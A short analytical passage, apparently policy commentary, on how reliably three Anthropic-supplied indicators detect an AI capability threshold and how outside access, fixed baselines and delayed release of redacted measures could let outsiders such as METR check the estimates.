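If each indicator misses a real crossing 20% of the time, requiring two out of three to agree also roughly halves the misses. The benefit is smaller when the indicators share a fault. For example, staff surveys and counts of merged code both depend on how enthusiastically employees use AI, and Anthropic supplies the data for all three indicators.

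Outside access means the company is no longer the only judge of the estimates, though it doesn't make them less noisy. Anthropic could make this access more useful by fixing the baseline period and the list of models in advance, and by publishing the ratio from each new version of the index next to the earlier ones. It could also release the redacted measures after a delay. Anthropic withholds them because they could speed up competitors, but in a field moving this fast, year-old measures would help competitors much less and would still let outsiders check METR's conclusion.
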